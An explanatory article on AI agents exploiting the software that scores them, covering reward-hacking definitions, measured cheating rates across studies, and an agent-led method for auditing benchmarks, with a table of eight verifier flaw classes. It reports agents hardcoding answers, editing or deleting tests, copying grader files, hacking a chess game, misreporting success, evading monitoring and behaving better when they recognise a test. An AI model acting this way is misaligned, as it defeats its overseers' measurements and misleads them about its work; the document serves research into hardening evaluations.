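# Using AI agents to find exploits in the systems that score them

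## What does it mean to exploit a scoring system?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task over many steps. Developers and researchers run agents on thousands of tasks, far more than people could score by hand, so software does most of the scoring. Some faults in that software let an agent get full marks for work it has not done. Researchers have begun using agents to look for these faults, hoping to fix them early.

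### From task to score

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) treats a task as an instruction in ordinary language, a verifier and a reference solution. The verifier decides the score. It is usually a set of test scripts, but it can also be a judge model, a second language model that grades the work. The reference solution is a known correct answer, often called the gold patch in code repair. It shows that the task can be solved and provides a check on the verifier, which should accept it.

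Another program, the harness, starts the agent in its workspace, gives it the instruction and tools, records each step and passes the result to the verifier. The verifier returns a score, which may be the share of tests passed or simply pass or fail. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent writes at the end of a run from the outcome, which is the state it leaves behind. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An agent can easily satisfy a verifier that reads only its final message. A verifier that inspects the database is harder to fool, but it still covers only what its author thought to check.

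Verifiers can also be too strict. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench, in part because the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After staff fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, Anthropic reported a score of 95%. Excessive strictness matters here because it can prevent an agent from passing with honest work.

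The score has two main uses. The average score over many tasks is used to rank models. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A task whose verifier is used this way is a training environment. The same task can be used for both purposes, but training is the larger market. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, quote an employee of one supplier who put requests for training at perhaps 10 to 20 times those for benchmarking.

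### A sorting task with three tests

Suppose agents are told to write a program that sorts any list of numbers in ascending order. The verifier consists of only three tests, all of which the agents can see. One agent writes a sorting routine, while another writes a program that stores the three expected answers and looks up the right one.

| Test | Input | Right answer | Sorting program | Program with stored answers |
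|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | pass | pass |
| Visible | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | pass | pass |
| Visible | 9, 7, 8, 7 | 7, 7, 8, 9 | pass | pass |
| Hidden | 6, 2, 10 | 2, 6, 10 | pass | fail |

Both programs score 3 out of 3, but only the first passes the hidden test, because the second has no answer stored for it.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a benchmark built partly on this principle. It uses 154 hard programming problems, leaves most of the tests in a folder where the agent can read and even edit them, and holds back a random 30%, up to ten per problem. A program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one may well contain stored answers, a practice known as hardcoding. This sign is imperfect, since some genuine attempts failed one hidden test because they were too slow or missed a rare case. In three other cases, Anthropic's coding agent,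 Claude Code, submitted a shortcut that passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the general problem, because the tests covered too little ground. A program that sorts only lists of up to four numbers would pass the tests in the table above for the same reason.

Hidden tests also don't help when every test checks for the wrong thing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, includes a real case. Researchers used GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving variants of them, on a buggy sorting program, and their tests measured whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. An empty list has nothing out of order, so the program passed, and it would have passed any hidden tests of the same design.

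### Reward hacking, exploits and hackable tasks

Storing the answers and returning an empty list are both reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as maximising a benchmark score without performing the underlying task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) points out that this is possible because scores are proxies. Passing unit tests stands in for working code, but code can pass the tests without working. Reward hacking does not require an intention to cheat, as GenProg only kept the variants that scored well.

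An exploit is a particular way of earning the score without doing the task. Zhong and colleagues use the word for a single successful hack, whereas *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the mechanism that gets round the verifier. There, a successful reward hack is a run that earns the target score by that mechanism without legitimately completing the task. The second usage is more useful because storing the answers counts as one exploit whether one agent does it or fifty do, and because a repair has to block the mechanism.

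A task is hackable if its verifier accepts at least one exploit, even if no agent has ever used it. One working exploit is enough to prove that a task is hackable, whereas a failed search may only mean that the searcher was not good enough. Closing one exploit does not guarantee that a task is safe. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which the agent has to set up a virtual display. Agents passed the verifier in three independent ways, by faking the software packages, the running process, or the command that reports the screen's dimensions. Blocking any one of these exploits would leave the other two open.

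The definitions differ on whether correct work done by improper means counts as an exploit. In one EvilGenie run, Google's Gemini altered the testing script before it last ran the tests, but the solution it submitted was correct by the original script. Gabor and colleagues counted this as reward hacking. Under Zeng and colleagues' wording, it would probably not be a successful hack, because the agent had done the task. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, counts any run in which the agent hardcodes an answer or modifies the test files, whether or not the solution is right. Such acts are easier to identify consistently, but counting them will include some runs with deserved scores. Shortcuts like Claude Code's are another grey area, because Gabor and colleagues class them as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking proper. Rates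 from studies with different definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

### Cheating as a measurement problem

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the government, defines the same conduct by its effect on measurement. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose website now lists it as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a mismatch between what the evaluator means a task to measure and how the task works in practice, and so solving it "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement." Under this definition, it does not matter whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have understood an unstated one. NIST's *Background*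 to the work states that the evaluator's intent is what matters, because an unintended solution invalidates the measurement regardless of why the model used it.

CAISI distinguishes two kinds of exploit. In the first, solution contamination, the agent gets information that gives the answer away and that it would not have in the real situation the test imitates. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for instance, agents repair real past bugs in open-source software. Later versions of the software already contain the repairs, and CAISI found OpenAI's model o3 fetching a later version to read the repair, which a programmer facing a new bug could not do. Agents can also find leaked answers without using the internet. In another benchmark, they found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. CAISI treats solution contamination separately from training-data contamination,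 where the benchmark's material was already in the data the model learned from.

In grader gaming, the agent exploits a gap in the scoring. For example, the evaluator wants the agent to fix an issue, but the verifier checks only that the unit tests pass. When OpenAI's o4-mini was given a bug that made a built-in check fail under certain conditions, it disabled the check, and the tests passed. On a benchmark where agents are supposed to attack a server through one known vulnerability, CAISI found that several models produced the required effect without using that vulnerability, in some cases by overloading the server.

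The sorting program with stored answers is an example of grader gaming. If the agent had instead found a file containing the answer to the hidden test, that would be solution contamination, and the hidden test would not have detected it. Fixing solution contamination requires putting the leaked information out of the agent's reach, while fixing grader gaming requires a better check. Wang and colleagues divide the underlying flaws into eight classes.

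### Three roles for an agent

An agent can exploit its scorer without being asked, search for exploits when instructed to, or come across a flaw during its own task and have the chance to report it. People often cite research on one of these roles as evidence about another, but that inference is rarely reliable.

To learn whether agents exploit scoring systems without being asked, evaluators have to give them ordinary tasks and examine afterwards how they got their scores. The CAISI and EvilGenie cases come from runs of this kind. The measured rate of exploitation depends on both what the agent tends to try and what the verifier lets through, so a low rate might mean a well-behaved agent or just a strict verifier. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. Attempts were much more common, but the harness undid some of them, for example by restoring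 the original test files before grading.

When an agent is told to hack, the result mostly doesn't depend on whether it is inclined to. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the task's instruction plus a prompt that told them to pass the verifier without solving the task. Such a search is blind if the agent cannot see the verifier's source code and verifier-aware if it can. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that earn the target score by an exploit. This rate is evidence about the verifier and the agent's skill, but it is poor evidence of what the agent would do unprompted. Passing runs also need to be checked, since an agent told to cheat may solve the task anyway. In Zhong and colleagues' study, a judge model classed about a quarter of the passing runs as legitimate.

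Testing whether agents report defects requires another kind of experiment. Gomez gave coding agents nine problems with known defects, where the tests rejected valid solutions or the test data were wrong. Some of the agents also had an escalation channel, a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority instead of carrying on. This kind of experiment can measure whether an agent notices the defect, whether it reports it or hacks, and whether its report is accurate. Checking accuracy requires a list of the real defects, compiled independently of the agents' reports. The experiment also needs tasks without defects, because otherwise an agent that complained about every task would look perfect.

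An agent that can find exploits when told to look for them may not report them unasked. There is also some reason to doubt that an agent that reports overly strict tests will report lax ones. An overly strict test rejects valid work, so the agent has little to lose by reporting it. A lax test benefits the agent, at least if training has taught it to pursue the score, and reporting the test may lower that score.

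### When the score is a training reward

An exploit on a benchmark makes a score wrong but leaves the model unchanged, whereas an exploit in training alters the model. A wrong benchmark score can still do real damage. NIST notes that it penalises models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions, and Wang and colleagues add that it directs research effort towards methods that only appear to work. But an evaluator who finds the exploit can repair the verifier and run the test again.

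Barber and Denain explain how GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, can reinforce an exploit. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and moves the model towards the better-scoring ones. In simplified form, each attempt's credit is its score minus the group's average. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a hard task. Sixty-three are honest failures and score 0, while one stores the answers to the visible tests and scores 1. The average is 1/64, or about 0.016, so the exploit receives a credit of about +0.984 and each honest failure about −0.016. This update strengthens only the exploit. If some honest attempts had also succeeded, they would have received the same credit as the exploit, because the verifier would have given them the same score.

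The figure of 64 is realistic. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed would train on a task only if it had a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, since a task that no attempt passes may be impossible. A single exploit would satisfy the one-success rule, so an impossible task with a lax verifier could enter training as a hard but feasible one, and the model could learn only the exploit from it. This is presumably why one interviewee put soundness above everything else: "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked."

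Training strengthens whatever scores well, which Rogero calls almost a tautology. How far reward hacking spreads beyond the original task is an empirical question, and the findings he reviews are not reassuring. Anthropic found that learning to reward hack drastically increased other unintended behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research gave versions of o3 conflicting beliefs about what people wanted and what the grader would reward. As training progressed, the model increasingly did what it believed the grader would reward. Repairing the verifier after a model has learned to hack stops further reinforcement but does not remove what the model has already learned. Anthropic did reduce the spread by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, so that a hack no longer went against its instructions.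 Rogero says this method has known gaps and that researchers do not understand well why it works.

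## How often do agents exploit their scorers unasked?

Published rates of unprompted reward hacking range from 0% to 100% of runs on a task. Rates vary with both the model and the task, and many of the highest come from tasks that are faulty, impossible or very hard. They also depend on which files and websites an agent can reach, what its instructions say, and what the researchers count as a hack.

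### METR's findings on o3

In June 2025, METR, a research group that tests how well AI models carry out long technical tasks, described a series of cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. The report focuses on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which METR ran on software tasks (HCAST) and AI research tasks (RE-Bench). An early version of o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of HCAST runs and roughly 30% of RE-Bench runs, including every run of one RE-Bench task.

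In one case METR asked for a fast piece of numerical code. o3 submitted a program that found the answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared to run almost instantly. METR offers several possible reasons why such exploits were so much more common on RE-Bench. The model could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may also have suggested the idea. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran them in a different harness. METR did not test these explanations separately, but later studies are relevant to the first two.

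Older cases of reward hacking, such as GenProg's empty list, involved programs that could not represent what their designers wanted. o3 seems able to recognize, at least sometimes, that a hack is not what the user wants. When METR asked it whether one of its hacking plans adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, although on some other tasks it reliably answered that its hacks were acceptable. METR had also paid people to do the same tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. People did have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

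The rates are probably too low, because each detection method can miss hacks. METR searched RE-Bench for suspiciously high scores and had another model read the HCAST runs, then checked the flagged runs by hand. When it tried both methods on the same RE-Bench runs of an older Claude model, it found five hacks in total. The score search caught three of them, and the model reading the runs caught four.

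### Tasks that agents can do honestly

Rates tend to be low where an agent has a fair chance of passing honestly. Hamin and Edelman report that when CAISI searched its past logs, it found that agents had passed by cheating in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 0.1% for looking up the repair and 0.2% for gaming the tests. The rate was highest, at 4.8%, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the benchmark where agents attack a server through a known vulnerability.

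These averages hide differences between models and between tasks. CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and all five cases of test gaming it found came from o4-mini, a rate of 1% for that model. On CVE-Bench, which had only 15 tasks, the hacks clustered by task, with several models finding ways around the intended vulnerability in the same few. The 4.8% rate therefore at least partly reflects those tasks, and closing a handful of loopholes would have lowered it.

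*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses tasks designed to test whether agents take a shortcut when an honest solution is available, whereas CAISI's logs came from runs made for other purposes. The multi-step tasks imitate data processing, log analysis and performance work, and their instructions do not mention cheating or monitoring. Software records every command and file access, and a separate program recomputes the right answers outside the agent's reach, so a run can count as both correct and an exploit. Among 13 models, the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

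In one of Thaman's examples, an agent had to find certain entries in a large service log, which took about eight steps when done properly. In one run, o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found a file meant only for the grader, and copied the answers from it in two steps. When Thaman removed the file, o3 did the work honestly, so it evidently could do the task and had copied the answers because the file was there.

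Thaman gave each model 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, in which each task depends on the results of the one before. A model with no exploits in 75 runs could still have a true exploit rate of up to about 4%, so Sonnet 4.5 may sometimes cheat even though its measured rate was 0%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it tested on hacking puzzles with clear rules and a defined route to the solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, used shortcuts, workarounds and sometimes actions that the rules explicitly prohibited. It gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit it when asked. This makes questioning an agent a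 poor way to detect cheating, though METR had found that o3 openly described its hacks.

Similar behavior also occurs outside tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research group Transluce. About 2% of them included severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success, and about the same share included severe cases of agents evading monitoring or review. In one session, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. Most of these sessions presumably had no verifier scoring the agent, so the figures do not directly measure reward hacking. They are some evidence, though, that the behavior seen in benchmarks is not limited to artificial puzzles.

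### Faulty, impossible and very hard tasks

The rate of exploits can be high when honest work cannot succeed. The research group Palisade told models to win a game of chess against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) cites the latest version of Palisade's paper, in which o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of runs and never won normally. The earlier model o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs.

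The benchmark ImpossibleBench applies the same idea to programming. Its tests cannot be passed honestly, so, as Thaman explains, any program that passes must be exploiting them. The pass rate is therefore the cheating rate. However, the benchmark measures what agents do when the only alternative is failure, so its rates are not estimates of how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

An example shows why the two situations give such different rates. Suppose an agent always tries honest work first and exploits the verifier in half of the cases where that fails. On a task it can solve 90% of the time, it will exploit the verifier in 5% of runs. On an impossible task it will do so in 50% of runs, ten times as often, even though its disposition is the same.

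Real agents don't always follow this pattern, since o3 took the grader's file when it could have done the work. But several results fit it. Thaman found that models with exploit rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder variants, and suggests that the safety training in commercial models suppresses reward hacking only while an honest solution remains manageable. In chains of five tasks, the average exploit rate was 8.1% on the main tasks and 2.3% on a set of much simpler ones. Rogero reports that METR found a similar effect of difficulty in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026. In that report, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. It tried various elaborate ways to extract the grading material from the testing software.

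A cluster of hacks on one task is therefore a reason to inspect that task. It may be impossible because its author made a mistake, or it may be sound but too hard for the model, and the hacking rate alone doesn't show which. In either case, unless the agent has an escalation channel, its only honest option is to fail, perhaps with an explanation in a final message that the verifier never reads.

### Answers within reach

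Internet access makes it much easier for agents to find solutions instead of working them out. Cybench's puzzles come from past competitions, and competitors have posted write-ups of many of them. CAISI found three GPT-5 runs and one o3 run in which the model passed by finding a write-up or flag online, but no such runs by the other models it checked.

Later models have gone to greater lengths. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. In March 2026 an Anthropic investigation, summarised by Rogero, found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp, then looked for the encrypted answers and tried to decode them. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen others. In June the coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software repairs. The auditor judged that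 for 63% of the successful repairs, Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one.

That is much higher than CAISI's 0.1% for looking up repairs on SWE-bench Verified, but much of the difference may have nothing to do with how dishonest the models are. The model, the benchmark and the method of detection all differ. CAISI counted only cases that a person had confirmed, while Cursor's figure relies on a judge model's classification of where a solution came from. Cursor's percentage is also of successful runs, while CAISI's is of all runs. Looking up a repair counts as cheating under CAISI's definition, but it is not obvious that it always should, because programmers do it every day, and an agent with internet access and no rule against it could reasonably treat it as allowed.

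*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, reports on tests of 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles. Under baseline instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and all but one of the models cheated. Agents searched for published solutions, read flag files in the evaluation's infrastructure, and probed the software container they were running in. According to the paper, the puzzles were of medium difficulty, within reach of leading models but not trivial. This suggests that agents can cheat often when an answer is accessible, even if the task is feasible.

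Files on the machine can have the same effect as the internet. According to Rogero, METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol includes two examples. On one task the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

When Thaman reran tasks with simple protections, such as removing access to the grader's files, the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies the average fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents still completed as many tasks. But some agents look for ways around restrictions. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub during training, its agents tried other commands. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to learn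 how a benchmark's scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Telling agents not to cheat

METR tested whether asking o3 not to reward hack would stop it, using a task where it planned to do so in 80% of runs and adding a different request to the prompt each time. The rate was still 80% with "Please do not cheat", 70% with "please do not reward hack", and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. It was also 70% when METR told the model that its work would help researchers fighting Alzheimer's disease and asked it not to take shortcuts.

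METR ran each prompt only 20 times. With so few runs, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%, so the experiment is too small to rank the wordings. Still, none of them came close to solving the problem on this task.

Kouremetis tested instructions on a much larger scale, comparing three prompts: a baseline, a plain instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately without searching for the answer, and a strict version that listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even under the strict prompt, eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and an instruction increased cheating in four models. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the infrastructure.

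These two results may not conflict as much as they seem to. The models were different, and METR chose a task on which o3 was already hacking most of the time. Agents also may not have known that they shouldn't search the web until they were given a rule against it, whereas o3 apparently knew that its plan was unwelcome. Instructions probably help most when the agent might otherwise have thought the shortcut was allowed. This is a good reason to write clear rules, as CAISI recommends, but AISI's models took prohibited actions even when the rules were explicit.

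The shift in Kouremetis's results raises a further problem, because evaluators can prohibit only the exploits they think of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) introduces a benchmark built partly to examine this. The benchmark plants known loopholes in command-line tasks, so that software can detect with certainty when an agent uses one. It also varies how much the prompt reveals about the loophole, so researchers can check whether a warning also works against exploits it does not mention.

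Instructions can also encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six leading models in which agents shared a record of their work. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any could have seen a teammate's submission. Many real verifiers do accept work that passes the visible tests, but an agent could read the statement as permission to do whatever passes, which may explain some of the 33%.

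### What the percentages count

The studies do not all divide by the same thing.

| Source | Models and tasks | Rate | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 on HCAST | 0.7% | All runs |
| Hamin and Edelman | Several models on three benchmarks | 0.1% to 4.8% | All logs, counting only successful cheating |
| Thaman | 13 models on multi-step tasks | 0% to 13.9% | All runs, counting exploits whether or not the answer was right |
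| Kouremetis | 22 models on hacking puzzles | 37.1% | Passes only |
| Rogero, on Cursor's audit | Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro | 63% | Successful runs only |
| Rogero, on METR's 2026 report | Opus 4.6 on early MirrorCode tasks | About 80% | All attempts at the tasks, counting tries at hacking |

Dreadnode's models passed 41.5% of puzzles on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They therefore passed by cheating in 15.4% of all runs, which is 37.1% of the runs that passed. The right figure for judging how far to trust a pass is 37.1%, while 15.4% shows how often the agents got away with cheating.

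The rate also depends heavily on whether failed attempts count. On BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 succeeded in two of 18 documented attempts, so counting attempts gives a figure nine times higher than counting successes. In one CAISI comparison, all 14 models tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their runs. No guess worked, so the 0.3% figure includes none of them. It is debatable whether guessing counts as cheating. METR faced a similar question about runs in which o3 tried to read answers that did not exist, and it counted them as reward hacking because the habit might have come from training.

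The number of exploits counted also depends on how they are detected. Gabor and colleagues compared three methods in EvilGenie: hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a judge model that reads the solution. They found the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little. Thaman applied fixed rules to the logs. Manual checks found three false alarms among 50 flagged runs and no missed exploits among 50 unflagged runs. These are good results, but Thaman wrote the rules for exploits already thought of, and future models may find others.

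### Do more capable models cheat more?

Rogero calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models hack more. Cursor found that they generally did, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same trend, except among Anthropic's Claude models. SpecBench, which tests agents on long coding tasks, found less reward hacking from more capable models. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR did not regard the results as a robust measure of what Sol could do.

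More capable models could exploit their scorers either more or less often than weaker ones. They are more likely to find a loophole and make an exploit work, but they also have less need to, because they can do more tasks honestly. Which effect is larger should depend on how hard the tasks are for the models. On impossible tasks, greater skill doesn't help a model succeed honestly, so the rate of exploitation should rise with capability unless training has made the models less willing to cheat.

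Training seems to matter at least as much. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and the same initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. The comparison rules out architecture and initial training as explanations, but it does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, because the models differ in all their later training. The exceptions in the Cursor and ImpossibleBench results also group by developer, as one would expect if each company's training had a large effect.

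*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), published in TechRadar on 6 December, reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. The findings appear to come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched that week. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant.

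OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and GPT-6.2 Sol did so in 1.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. Rates for Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and those for the four models with downloadable weights from 16.6% to 44.1%. Two commercial models cheated most often, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

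A comparison of two models from the same company supports the idea of recent progress. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, while the newer Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Differences among the leading models are less certain, since GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1% is just outside that interval. The overall ranking does not fit well with a simple rule that more capable models cheat more, because the two strongest public models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are among the models that cheated least.

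These results do not overturn the earlier ones, because they mostly concern other situations. Gray Swan's tasks are ordinary, whereas the highest earlier rates came from tasks that the models could not do honestly or whose answers they could look up. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than exploiting a scorer. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, which has little to do with verifiers. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a record rate only five months before Gray Swan measured GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. OpenAI may well have improved its models in that time, but only a test of both models on both sets of tasks could show how much of the difference comes from such improvement.

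Another test found much higher cheating rates for the same Claude models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports results from an unfinished benchmark by Goodhart Labs. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan found equal rates for the two. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in nearly all of the environments, and two environments account for most of its average. A hard target and a weak verifier were again combined when Fable 5.2 cheated on a task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench. The task's scoring had known flaws, and peralice had raised the target score so that the agent could not easily reach it.

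The same post raises the possibility that some models behave better because they recognise a test. In one environment with an obvious temptation to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The post describes the work as very tentative, and the result comes from a single, rather artificial environment. But if the result holds more widely, a model that rarely cheats on a recognisable benchmark may cheat more often elsewhere.

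Nobody can yet correct the published figures for the effect of models recognising that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a sister model of Fable 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge with access to the model's internal activity concluded that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the models' behaviour changes as a result, which readers of a cheating benchmark would need.

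Models that rarely cheat on ordinary tasks may still behave worse elsewhere. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulated security tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. GPT-6 Astra is an earlier version than Gray Swan's GPT-6.2 Astra and had its cyber safeguards switched off, and the test did not measure exploitation of scorers. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models probably do cheat less on ordinary tasks than many of their rivals and some of their predecessors, but there is much less reason to think that they have stopped exploiting weak verifiers when honest work fails.

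### Finding a loophole and choosing to use it

An agent that exploits its scorer has shown that it can find at least that loophole. But a lack of exploits doesn't show that an agent can't find loopholes, because it may have noticed one and left it alone. Sonnet 4.5, which had an exploit rate of 0% in Thaman's benchmark, may have found no loopholes or may have noticed some and not used them.

In several experiments, the rate of cheating changed a great deal even though the model and the task stayed the same. Dreadnode's strict prompt cut cheating by about three quarters, and one added line cut Fable 5.2's by about four fifths. Neither change is likely to have made the models much worse at finding loopholes, so they probably cheated less mainly because they were less willing to use the loopholes they found.

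Agents also sometimes attempt exploits and fail. They guessed flags, always incorrectly, and edited SWE-bench Verified test files that the harness then restored. Most of Opus 4.6's attempts to recover the BrowseComp answers failed. For these agents, a low rate of successful hacks was partly due to luck or good engineering, and it could rise if their skills improved or they faced a weaker verifier.

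The rate at which agents exploit a verifier unprompted is a poor guide to how many loopholes it has. If models become more honest, ordinary runs will reveal fewer flawed tasks, but a less scrupulous model could still exploit the flaws. To find out how many loopholes there are, someone has to tell agents to look for them.

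## Can agents find the loopholes when told to look?

Agents that can read the verifier's source code find at least one exploit in nearly every task researchers have tested them on. Without the code, they find fewer exploits, and their success depends much more on the model and the kind of task.

### Auditing a benchmark from its code

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a program that guides a coding agent through an audit of a whole benchmark. They wanted to find flaws in advance because monitoring catches a hack only after it happens, and new benchmarks appear too often for people to check each one by hand. They used Claude Code as the agent in their experiments.

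The audit has three stages. The auditor first maps the evaluation. It locates the program that starts a run, the code that assigns the score, and every point where something an agent can change reaches the verifier. It also lists all the tasks so that it can later record which ones a flaw affects.

Next the auditor scans for eight known classes of flaw and notes where each flaw is in the code, how serious it is and which tasks it affects. Ordinary code-scanning tools speed this up because some flaws leave a recognisable pattern, but they are poor at spotting errors of logic, so the auditor also has to read the code.

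In the last stage, the auditor writes and runs an exploit, trying to earn the highest possible score without solving any task. The auditor must start the benchmark in the official way, without altering it beforehand, and may use only the information and actions that a model would have during a real run. If the exploit fails on some tasks, the auditor revises it and tries again. Wang and colleagues made the score the target because a score is much easier to verify than a written claim that a flaw exists.

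The finished exploit is a script that may run in place of the model. The auditor read the scoring code before writing the exploit, so a model in an ordinary evaluation might not think of it.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues derived their classes from past cases of reward hacking. In one case, the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the software's version history.

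| Class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the verifier share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the scoring |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution, on its own machine or at a public address |
| Running the agent's code | The verifier executes code or text that the agent supplied |
| Unprotected judge model | The agent's work enters the judge's prompt without clear separation, so the judge may treat it as instructions |
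| Weak string matching | The verifier looks for certain words or numbers and accepts any answer that contains them |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scoring code can award credit without checking the substance of the work |
| Trusting untrusted output | The verifier relies on test results or other records that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require, such as administrator rights |

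Shipping answers with the test leads to what CAISI calls solution contamination, and most of the other classes allow grader gaming. GenProg's empty list passed because of a gap in the scoring logic. Wang and colleagues also wrote a 30-question checklist for benchmark designers. One of its checks, submitting an empty answer to every task to see whether any scores above zero, would have caught the empty list.

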